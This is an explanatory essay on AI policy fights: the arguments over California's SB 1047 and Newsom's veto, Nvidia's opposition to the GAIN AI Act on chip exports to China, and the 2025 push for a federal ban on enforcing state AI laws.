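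Most of the public argument took place between June and August, over a text that differed from both of these. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, summarizes that text. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted the July wording in an open letter to Wiener.

| Provision | February | June and July | Final text, August |
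|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Exempt from most duties | Covered above 3 × 10^25 further operations | Covered only if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
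| Penalty of perjury | On the safety determination | On the annual certification | None |
| Shutdown ability | Copies in a person's custody or control | All covered models, and derivatives the developer controlled | Only models the developer controlled |
| Civil penalties against developers | For any violation | For any violation | Mainly after harm or an imminent threat to the public |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.

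### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator wrote in a June letter that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Roughly 140 start-ups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of Coursera, warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that perjury could bring "fines and even jail time". In the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted an exodus, saying "No rational startup founder or academic researcher is going to risk jail time" to advance the technology.

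The bill did create a way to go to jail, though which act would send someone there remained in dispute. The Legislature's lawyers noted in their summary of the first version that it expanded the crime of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out that perjury carries a sentence of up to four years in California. From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, an essay opposing the bill, quotes a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on extra incarceration.

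By July the bill required a senior officer to sign a yearly certification, under penalty of perjury, that assessed the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 1, 2024), Senator Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." He added that people can also commit perjury on a tax return or a driver's license application.

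In a hypothetical case, an officer certifies in March that the company's tests did not show its model giving serious help toward making a biological weapon. In June a stranger gets around the safeguards and obtains such help. If the officer believed the March statement, it was not perjury, however poor the tests were. If the officer had already read a report showing that the model gave this help, signing would probably have been perjury, even if nobody had ever misused the model. Y Combinator's sentence treated misuse as proof of perjury, although either can happen without the other.

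Andreessen Horowitz replied on August 2 that the legal standard is "willfulness", which means being willing to commit the act and knowing the facts. This does little to support Y Combinator's claim, because the definition still requires knowledge. The firm had a better argument about what officers would have to swear to. An officer who certifies a company's accounts can check them against a ledger, but there is no settled way to measure the risk that a safety plan will fail. California's perjury law also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who swore flatly that a model was safe could therefore risk a perjury charge without having lied in the usual sense. Careful wording would remove most of that risk, since an officer can know that "our tests found no such ability" is true.

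Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would have officers list every conceivable danger, making the certifications less informative. That is plausible, and companies' risk disclosures to investors are often written this way. It is a reason to think the clause was badly designed, which is a much less serious complaint than the claim that founders would go to prison for other people's crimes.

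Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a fact-check by the Washington think tank, classed the jail claim as a misrepresentation. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win, because intent is hard to prove, though some people feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. Legislators removed the clause in August, so lying to the state about a safety plan would have brought only civil liability. If Brookings is right that perjury charges are rare, removing the clause took away opponents' most frightening argument without weakening the bill much.

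### Start-ups and the thresholds

The first version of the bill had no minimum cost, so the fear that it would reach small companies was reasonable. Computing gets cheaper, and 10^26 operations, which only a very large company could afford in 2024, might be within a small firm's budget ten years later. Wiener said his concern for start-ups led to the amendment that added the $100 million floor. After that, a company could train any number of $5 million models with no obligations under the bill.

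Opponents continued to say that the bill covered start-ups. Midha argued that the dollar figure had "the same fundamental flaws" as the count of operations because nobody knew whether it included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The June text partly resolved this by counting only the cost of computing power at average cloud prices, which excluded salaries and data, but it did not specify how to treat failed runs. Y Combinator suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software", which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

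Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case, with both good and bad points. The firm wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model. A company can raise $300 million and spend it on ten models, or on salaries. Some companies that investors call start-ups would have been covered, but a firm that spends $100 million training one model can afford a safety plan. It was misleading to group such firms with two-person start-ups.

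The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was expensive. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would need about 21 million hours to reach the threshold. At $2 to $3 an hour, that is around $40 million to $60 million. No small company was spending that much to fine-tune someone else's model. But prices would fall, and in August legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million.

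Two of the firm's other claims were mistaken. It wrote that the bill would cover "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way", but the duties fell on developers, and the June text defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model using enough computing power to cross a threshold. The firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 and adding that GPT-4 probably did too. But its computing figures were for training the models from scratch, which had a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached that threshold.

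Another claim, which did not depend on any threshold, was that a start-up that had built its product on a large developer's model might "suddenly lose access" if the attorney general had the model shut down. This could have happened, although under the June text a court could order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A shutdown would have harmed customers, but its purpose was to end access to a model that a court had found dangerous. The final text required developers planning a shutdown to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but it had no similar provision for ordinary business customers.

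### Proving that a model is safe

Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that coders and entrepreneurs would have to "predict every possible use of their model".

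No version of the bill required proof. The first came closest, because a developer seeking the lighter treatment had to rule out hazardous capabilities before training the model and swear to the basis for its conclusion. It also had to allow for changes that outside experts might make to the model later. Few honest developers at the frontier could have done this with confidence, but they could adopt the safeguards instead and train anyway. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, legislators soon added protection for good-faith errors. A developer that had wrongly ruled out a danger would count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements.

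Midha's interview appeared on June 19, the day after the Assembly committee agreed to remove the lighter track and the day before the amended text was published. From then until August, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. A group of Caltech researchers called this task virtually impossible. Brookings responded that, under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

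Ng's version of the objection is harder to dismiss. He argued that leading researchers disagreed about how to protect a model against misuse, so developers could not know what the bill required of them. Andreessen Horowitz likewise complained that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not. Supporters could answer that the law often requires people to act reasonably without listing the steps, as it does with surgeons. But surgeons can look to colleagues and textbooks for normal practice, whereas in 2024 developers had been testing frontier models for dangerous abilities for only a few years.

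Legislators settled on "reasonable care", a term courts have interpreted for centuries. Brookings judged that the change probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", and thought that misreadings of the bill's earlier wording had helped cause it. If so, a false claim about the bill helped weaken its standard, though the change also addressed a fair complaint about vagueness.

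Members of Congress who opposed the bill made a related mistake in August when they objected that firms would have to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. The Nation (2024) called this "simply not true", because developers only had to consider such guidance. That was correct for the bill's text that summer, but the February version had required developers without a safety determination to implement all of the guidance, so the objection was out of date rather than invented.

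### Open models and the "kill switch"

Anyone can copy and change an open model because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot switch those copies off. Y Combinator therefore wrote that the shutdown requirement, together with the safety tests, "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Midha expected open-source research in the United States to be "completely crushed", and Li said the "kill switch" would destroy it.

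Wiener answered that the shutdown requirement covered only models still under the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear", but the amended text was still unclear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so the words about control applied only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a developer would therefore have to be able to stop every covered model, including those it had given away. However, the definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy, and on that reading any copy outside the developer's control was exempt. Brookings, which sharply criticized most of the opponents' claims, called this one ambiguous. In August legislators added the words about control after "a covered model" as well, which resolved the ambiguity.

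No change to the shutdown clause could fix a deeper problem for open models, which was that people could remove their safeguards. Brookings noted that determined people could do this to leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Developers would know this, so a jury might decide that publishing a model able to help with a biological weapon was not reasonable care. The bill would then have discouraged open release of the most dangerous models, as its supporters intended. It would not have directly affected open models costing less than $100 million, which were nearly all of them.

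The prospect was more serious for Meta, which gives away its Llama models and opposed the bill, and for start-ups that expected to build on future versions of Llama. The objection that the bill put some burden on open development was therefore sound, but calling the bill a "ban" was wrong. The burden would have been hard to measure, because existing negligence law might already make a developer liable for a reckless release. The final wording was also untidy, because it counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excluded a copy fine-tuned for $2.50. Developers would still have had to plan for such changes, because the safety plan had to describe how the company tested for the risks of later modification.

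### Leaving California

Midha said, "Most startups will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries." Y Combinator argued that developers would have "a massive incentive" to move because companies elsewhere would be free of the burden. In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI also warned that talent would leave the state and said Congress should set the rules. Google opposed the bill too. These were mostly predictions about what others would do, and neither Midha nor Y Combinator announced that their own firm was leaving.

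Wiener replied that leaving California would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. He compared the bill with the state's privacy law. He also wrote that Miami and Austin were not real rivals to San Francisco.

Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that the bill contained no such rule. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention doing business in California, either that summer or in the final version. Courts usually presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. A court would probably still have applied the rules on release to a model offered to Californians, since states routinely regulate products sold to their residents. It is less clear that a Texas company training a model in Texas would have had to follow California's rules on training. Wiener was therefore too confident in claiming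 that companies could not escape any of the bill by moving, as was Y Combinator in claiming that those outside California could escape all of it. Legislators could have fixed the problem by adding one sentence on which companies the bill covered, but they did not.

The firm argued both that the bill would burden interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the US Constitution and that the bill would not apply to developers outside California at all. Lawyers are allowed to offer conflicting arguments as alternatives, but the second argument greatly weakens the first.

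The firm's evidence that companies would leave California was thin. It cited companies that had moved their headquarters or opened large offices elsewhere, such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Tesla and Apple, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, but none of this had to do with AI safety law. The firm also warned that SB 1047 resembled the EU's AI Act and pointed out that Apple and Meta had just withheld AI products from Europe, though they had done so over other laws. California has long regulated technology, and Governor Gavin Newsom said it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill never took effect, so nobody can say how many companies would have left.

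### Anthropic's terms and the August amendments

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Its main request was that the state hold companies responsible for results instead of enforcing particular precautions before anything had gone wrong. Legislators largely agreed. Brookings called this change the most significant amendment and judged that it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill, because the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent.

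The final text was slightly less lenient. It limited the largest penalties to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It listed court orders as a separate remedy without that limit, so the attorney general could arguably still have asked a judge to make a company write a safety plan it had neglected. Even so, Anthropic's amendment removed most of the financial pressure to comply early, and a fine is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that has already killed thousands of people. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that officials who mandated them too soon might choose the wrong ones.

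The change also made Wiener's account of the bill more accurate. In his July letter he had told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the text at that time allowed civil penalties for any violation, whether or not it caused harm. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill created new liability, and Wiener was wrong, at least on that point, to call it far narrower than existing law.

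Several of the changes matched complaints in Andreessen Horowitz's letter of August 2, less than three weeks before the amended text appeared. Legislators removed the perjury clause, set a minimum cost threshold for fine-tuning and corrected the shutdown wording. They replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard and exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records requests, which the firm had feared competitors would use. They also replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, published by From the New World, called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence" and said the division had gone "in name only". The second criticism was partly fair, because the board would approve changes to the thresholds, but companies would now report to the attorney general.

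The amendments partly won over Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill a few days later, and in September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors stayed opposed.

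### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments had weakened the bill, and the industry's campaign is one likely reason. The campaign included a website, stopsb1047.com, where Andreessen Horowitz gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also come out against the bill by the final vote.

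Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not repeat the claims about jail, start-ups or a ban on open models. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and acknowledged that California might have to act alone.

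Newsom's first reason fits poorly with the campaign against the bill, whose opponents had complained for months that it would reach small developers. He objected that it would miss them, and a law written to satisfy him would have covered more companies. His point gained some support in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best of its day. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at under $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. Supporters of a high threshold can answer that new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest models, so testing those gives some warning before cheaper ones catch up.

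His second reason was the old argument for regulating uses instead of models, which European executives had made in 2023. That argument is weakest for biological weapons, because the only user who matters is a criminal, who will ignore the rules. It was also a little unfair to the bill, which required developers to guard against critical harms but added no duties for a model's everyday uses.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called Newsom's veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from the California State Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, the same day, Newsom announced that experts would help the state work out its next steps. The experts included Fei-Fei Li, and their work contributed to SB 53, a narrower successor that Newsom signed a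 year later.

### How much the lobbying mattered

Lobbying clearly changed the text. Anthropic asked for a specific amendment and got most of it, and Wiener had publicly invited Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz to send him detailed proposals. The other changes are harder to attribute, because investors, academics and legislators' staff all made the same complaints. A careful drafter might also have corrected the shutdown clause without any campaign.

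The veto is harder to explain. Newsom preferred to regulate uses of AI, as did the industry, and Midha had asked legislators to "target misuses, not models". Earlier in September Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers, so he shared at least one of the opponents' concerns. Lobbyists may have persuaded him, or he may already have held these views. He also had to consider Pelosi's opposition and an industry on which the state's tax revenue partly depends. He did not oppose AI laws in general, since by his own count he had signed more than a dozen in the previous thirty days.

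There is no direct evidence that the false claims decided the outcome. Legislators had removed the perjury clause before the bill reached Newsom, and large majorities passed it after hearing Wiener's rebuttals. The claims may have had an earlier, less direct effect by persuading founders that the bill threatened them personally, which made a dispute about a few very large developers look like a revolt by small ones.

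## Nvidia and the chip export bill of 2025

A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, "doomer" became an insult in a dispute over trade with China. In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. The bill required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, which had the most to lose, linked the bill to people who fear AI, even though it contained no rules on how developers build, test or release AI models.

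The sponsors tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. The Senate passed its version, including the GAIN AI Act, on October 9, but the House version had no similar provision. Members of both parties then introduced the measure as a separate bill, in the House on October 31 and in the Senate on November 6.

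### How American buyers would have come first

The November text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered data-center chips that exceeded any of several technical limits. The main limit was a "total processing performance" of 4,800, or less for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). The bill also covered chips with very fast memory, including the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China.

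A seller would need a license to supply such a chip to anyone in a "country of concern", or to a company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in one. There were about two dozen of these countries, including China. To get the license, the seller had to certify that it had done or could promise the following:

1. It had published a notice inviting American buyers to ask about the chips, and had waited at least 15 business days.
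2. It had given preference to any American buyer that asked for some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. It had no backlog of American orders for those chips, or for comparable ones made in much the same way.
4. It could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, over the next 12 months.
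5. It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

Without the certification, the Commerce Department had to refuse the license.

The backlog rule would probably have mattered more than the right of first refusal in the first two steps, which got most of the attention. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a company in Beijing. Few American firms would have bought them instead, because they could get much better chips. But if Nvidia was late with even one documented order from a Texas start-up for a comparable chip, it had a backlog and could not honestly certify that it had none.

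The rule's effect depended largely on what counted as late. The bill's test was "commercially standard production and delivery lead times", and in late 2024 Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line, were booked up for about a year. The rule would have changed little if officials accepted a year's wait as standard, but it could have stopped nearly all sales to China during a shortage if they insisted on three months.

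The sponsors wanted to help start-ups and universities, but the bill gave neither group priority over larger American buyers. It also gave officials no power to choose among Americans who wanted the same chips, so Nvidia could have sold all of them to Microsoft.

### "Doomer science fiction"

Nvidia had usually avoided public fights over policy, and Fortune (2025) described its attack on the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as a clear departure. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days to limit chip exports to most countries outside a small group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

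In September Nvidia described the GAIN AI Act as a return of the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware on September 4 that the rule was "based on doomer science fiction, and should not be revived", and accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn President Trump's AI Action Plan. In another statement to Tom's Hardware that week, Nvidia called the bill "just another variation" of the rule and added, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world."

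According to a summary by TheFly, The New York Times (2025) reported on September 9 that Nvidia was portraying the Republican-proposed rules as left-wing paranoia from people it called AI doomers. Fudzilla, using OpenSecrets data, reported that Nvidia spent nearly $3.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. Those totals cover all of Nvidia's lobbying, not just this bill.

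The "decel" label fitted the bill badly, because the bill was meant to get American developers more chips, which could let them move faster. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment", and its Senate co-sponsors in November included the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick. The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), declared that Americans should be in the best position to "innovate and harness the potential" of AI.

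Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also campaigns for AI safety rules, was one of the bill's most active supporters, so Nvidia could reply that doomers might have promoted the bill even if its sponsors were not doomers themselves. But the group's September 9 letter to Senate leaders, written jointly with Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, was about chip supply, start-ups and competition with China. It did not mention extinction or loss of control over AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Calling the bill's supporters doomers did not address these arguments, and the Senate passed the measure a month later.

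The comparison of the bill to the Diffusion Rule was more reasonable but still overstated. Both would have restricted exports partly to benefit American users. The September amendment also required licenses for many countries besides China, though it exempted close allies, and it did not expressly exclude chips meant for use outside data centers. That gave some basis for Nvidia's complaint that the bill would affect "any industry that uses mainstream computing chips". The November text dropped the wider license requirement and excluded chips not meant for data centers.

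News coverage exaggerated the bill too. Tom's Hardware reported that the bill would stop Nvidia from selling the H100 or anything better outside the United States. The September amendment called for denying licenses for the most powerful chips, but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force.

Banks questioned the company's motives in return. "Their opposition makes me very suspicious," he said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition*. Nvidia had money at stake, since The New York Times put its possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the next year. But this financial interest doesn't show that its criticisms of the bill were wrong.

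### Were American customers going without?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backed the bill, answered Nvidia's claim about American customers by quoting what its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." The group added that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily serve Americans first and export the rest.

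Huang's remark shows that customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, but not that sales to China caused the shortage. Nvidia said that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products. That could well have been true of H20s it had already built, which no longer took up factory capacity. The claim is less plausible for new H20s, which needed some of the same scarce memory and packaging lines as the chips Americans were waiting for. Outsiders could not tell whether it was true without knowing how Nvidia divided the memory and packaging among its products.

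The group's argument about plentiful chips was also slightly oversimplified. Even with no shortage, Nvidia would have had to publish notices, wait weeks and risk penalties if officials later judged a certification false.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill

Two of Nvidia's largest customers supported the bill, which Nvidia opposed. Microsoft did so publicly and officials at Amazon's cloud unit did so in private, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Recorder (2025). Anthropic also supported it, while Meta and Google took no position. In the dispute over SB 1047, investors had often spoken for the small companies they said that bill would hurt, but Microsoft and the Amazon officials gave their own views on the chip bill.

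Microsoft and Amazon had reason to support the bill because of an exemption that had little to do with waiting behind Chinese buyers. The exemption, which was in the November text but not the September amendment, covered American companies that the government designated as "trusted". These companies could send chips to their own data centers abroad without a license, provided they kept ownership and control and the data centers were not in a country of concern. They also had to keep most of their computing power in the United States and limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent. Fudzilla reported that both companies had complained about license delays for regions such as the Middle East. investingLive (2025) also identified the exemption as the clause that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored.

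The companies' statements suggest that the exemption mattered more to them than the shortage. In late October, Microsoft's finance chief said the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. The next day, Amazon's chief executive said power might be the bottleneck, though chips could become the bottleneck later. Both remarks appear in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). Andreessen's comparison with Baptists and bootleggers applies better here than the word "doomer", because some of the bill's supporters stood to gain from a specific clause.

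No public report appears to document Nvidia or the government pressuring Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic over their support for the bill. Nvidia held roughly 80 percent of the market and had more orders than it could fill, so it could have punished a buyer by delivering late, and outsiders would have struggled to tell this from an ordinary delay. Amazon may have kept its support private because it feared such retaliation, or because it saw no benefit in publicly opposing both its main chip supplier and the White House.

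### The case against the bill

*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, written by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a fuller argument than Nvidia had. Howell's best point was that the bill confused security with protectionism. An H20 that is dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military is still dangerous after every American customer has been served, and if it is harmless, there is no security reason to make a Chinese buyer wait. Supporters could answer that relative position matters in the AI race, so a chip sold to China during a shortage helps China and deprives the United States. That is a coherent reason for the bill, but it concerns industrial policy at least as much as defense.

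Howell also argued that lost sales would leave Nvidia with less money for research. But the rule would have blocked the most exports when chips were sold out, which is also when Nvidia would have lost the least money, because it could have sold the same chips to Americans. Chips like the H20 are an exception, because few Americans wanted them. Howell also warned that licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to American customers, but this argument was weaker because domestic sales needed no license.

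Nvidia and Trump administration officials also objected that selling to China kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's, as Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned that China was already rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). If he was right, his warning also undercuts the case for selling, because a country determined to make its own chips can use imported ones to train better models in the meantime without becoming dependent on them.

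Brookings argued that under the bill, a Chinese buyer who knew an American could take the chips at the last minute would offer less or negotiate with somebody else. It also thought that publicizing pending deals would push prices down. The second objection was stronger against the September amendment, which made sellers disclose price and quantity, than against the November Senate text, which said they need not publish prices, contract terms or customers' names.

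It had fair concerns that the definition of "backlog" was vague and that officials would judge a company's forecasts with hindsight. The November text partly addressed the second concern by judging a seller on what it knew at the time, including what it had told investors. A remark like Huang's "sold out" could therefore have counted against Nvidia. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft were among its donors, but it argued against their position on the bill.

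Some officials thought the law unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already restrict exports, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. But the department could choose not to, and it had just reopened sales of the H20.

### How the bill failed

In September, Sacks began urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure. By mid-November the White House's legislative office had joined the effort, and officials were calling House leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) put the bill's chances at "slim to none".

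On December 3, Huang met Trump and members of Congress. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but criticized the GAIN AI Act, which would have required this, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. The same day, a person familiar with the defense bill told Bloomberg that its current draft did not include the act, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Congress passed the defense bill that month without the act.

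The White House had been working against the bill for more than two months before Huang's visit, so the visit may not have been decisive, despite its timing. Nvidia's influence probably mattered most at the White House, where Huang had persuaded important officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. Those officials had their own strategic reasons for opposing the bill, and nothing suggests that their opposition depended on believing doomers were behind it.

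### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defense bill

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote this into a rule on January 15. The rule requires officials to review each application for the H200 and similar chips individually instead of presuming they should refuse it.

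The rule borrowed one of the GAIN AI Act's main ideas by requiring exporters to certify that the United States had enough supply and that the sale would not delay American orders. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a cap on sales to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. Banks later said that the rule had incorporated his bill's "core principles". He was right about the supply test, but the rule did not give American buyers first refusal, and overall it made exports easier.

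Banks then proposed a stricter law, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and got a version of it into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

| | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | Commerce rule, January 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | No ban; the seller needs a license | Outside the relaxed policy | No exports to countries of concern for 18 months |
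| Who certifies that US supply is safe | The seller | The seller | The Commerce Department, to Congress |
| Use of chips over the internet | Not covered | Exporters must screen remote users | The department must certify that exports won't enable unauthorized access |

That September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the new provisions. Warren, who had criticized Huang for lobbying senators in private, objected again to Nvidia's influence.

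In November news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said this made new chip limits more likely to pass. PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Both chambers had been working on the provisions since the summer, and the allegations have no bearing on whether the provisions are good policy. But the allegations made it harder for politicians to side with Nvidia.

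On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding three chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills were the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the text drew on all three bills. Congress had not yet held its final votes, but Bloomberg expected it to pass the new controls within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

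## The 2025 fight over state laws: a federal ban, subpoenas and the charge of fearmongering

Although Nvidia wanted Congress to leave its chip sales alone, much of the technology industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

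### A ban without a federal standard

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". States could have kept such laws and passed new ones, but could not have enforced them. "Automated decision systems" go far beyond chatbots and include software that scores tenants or job applicants. The ban was deep in a section on modernizing federal computer systems, according to *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025). The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on May 22.

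The proposed freeze would have exempted state laws that made AI easier to deploy or streamlined permits and procurement, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. States could also have kept enforcing general laws that treated AI like any other product. But Congress offered no federal safety standard to replace the state rules.

### The "patchwork" argument

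Supporters of the federal ban argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of AI rules. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters, adding that the Constitution put the federal government in charge of interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress set one national rule but doesn't require it to, and companies already operate under different state laws on insurance, employment and privacy.

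Small companies made the argument in more detail in letters for a May 21 hearing, which appear with those of many other groups in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025). Several dozen start-up founders wrote that a patchwork of state laws "will break startups and small companies like ours" and counted more than 600 state AI bills that year. They wanted a moratorium as a "reset" before Congress wrote clear national standards. Most bills never become law, so the count is a poor measure of what a company has to obey, though a small firm may still have to pay somebody to track them.

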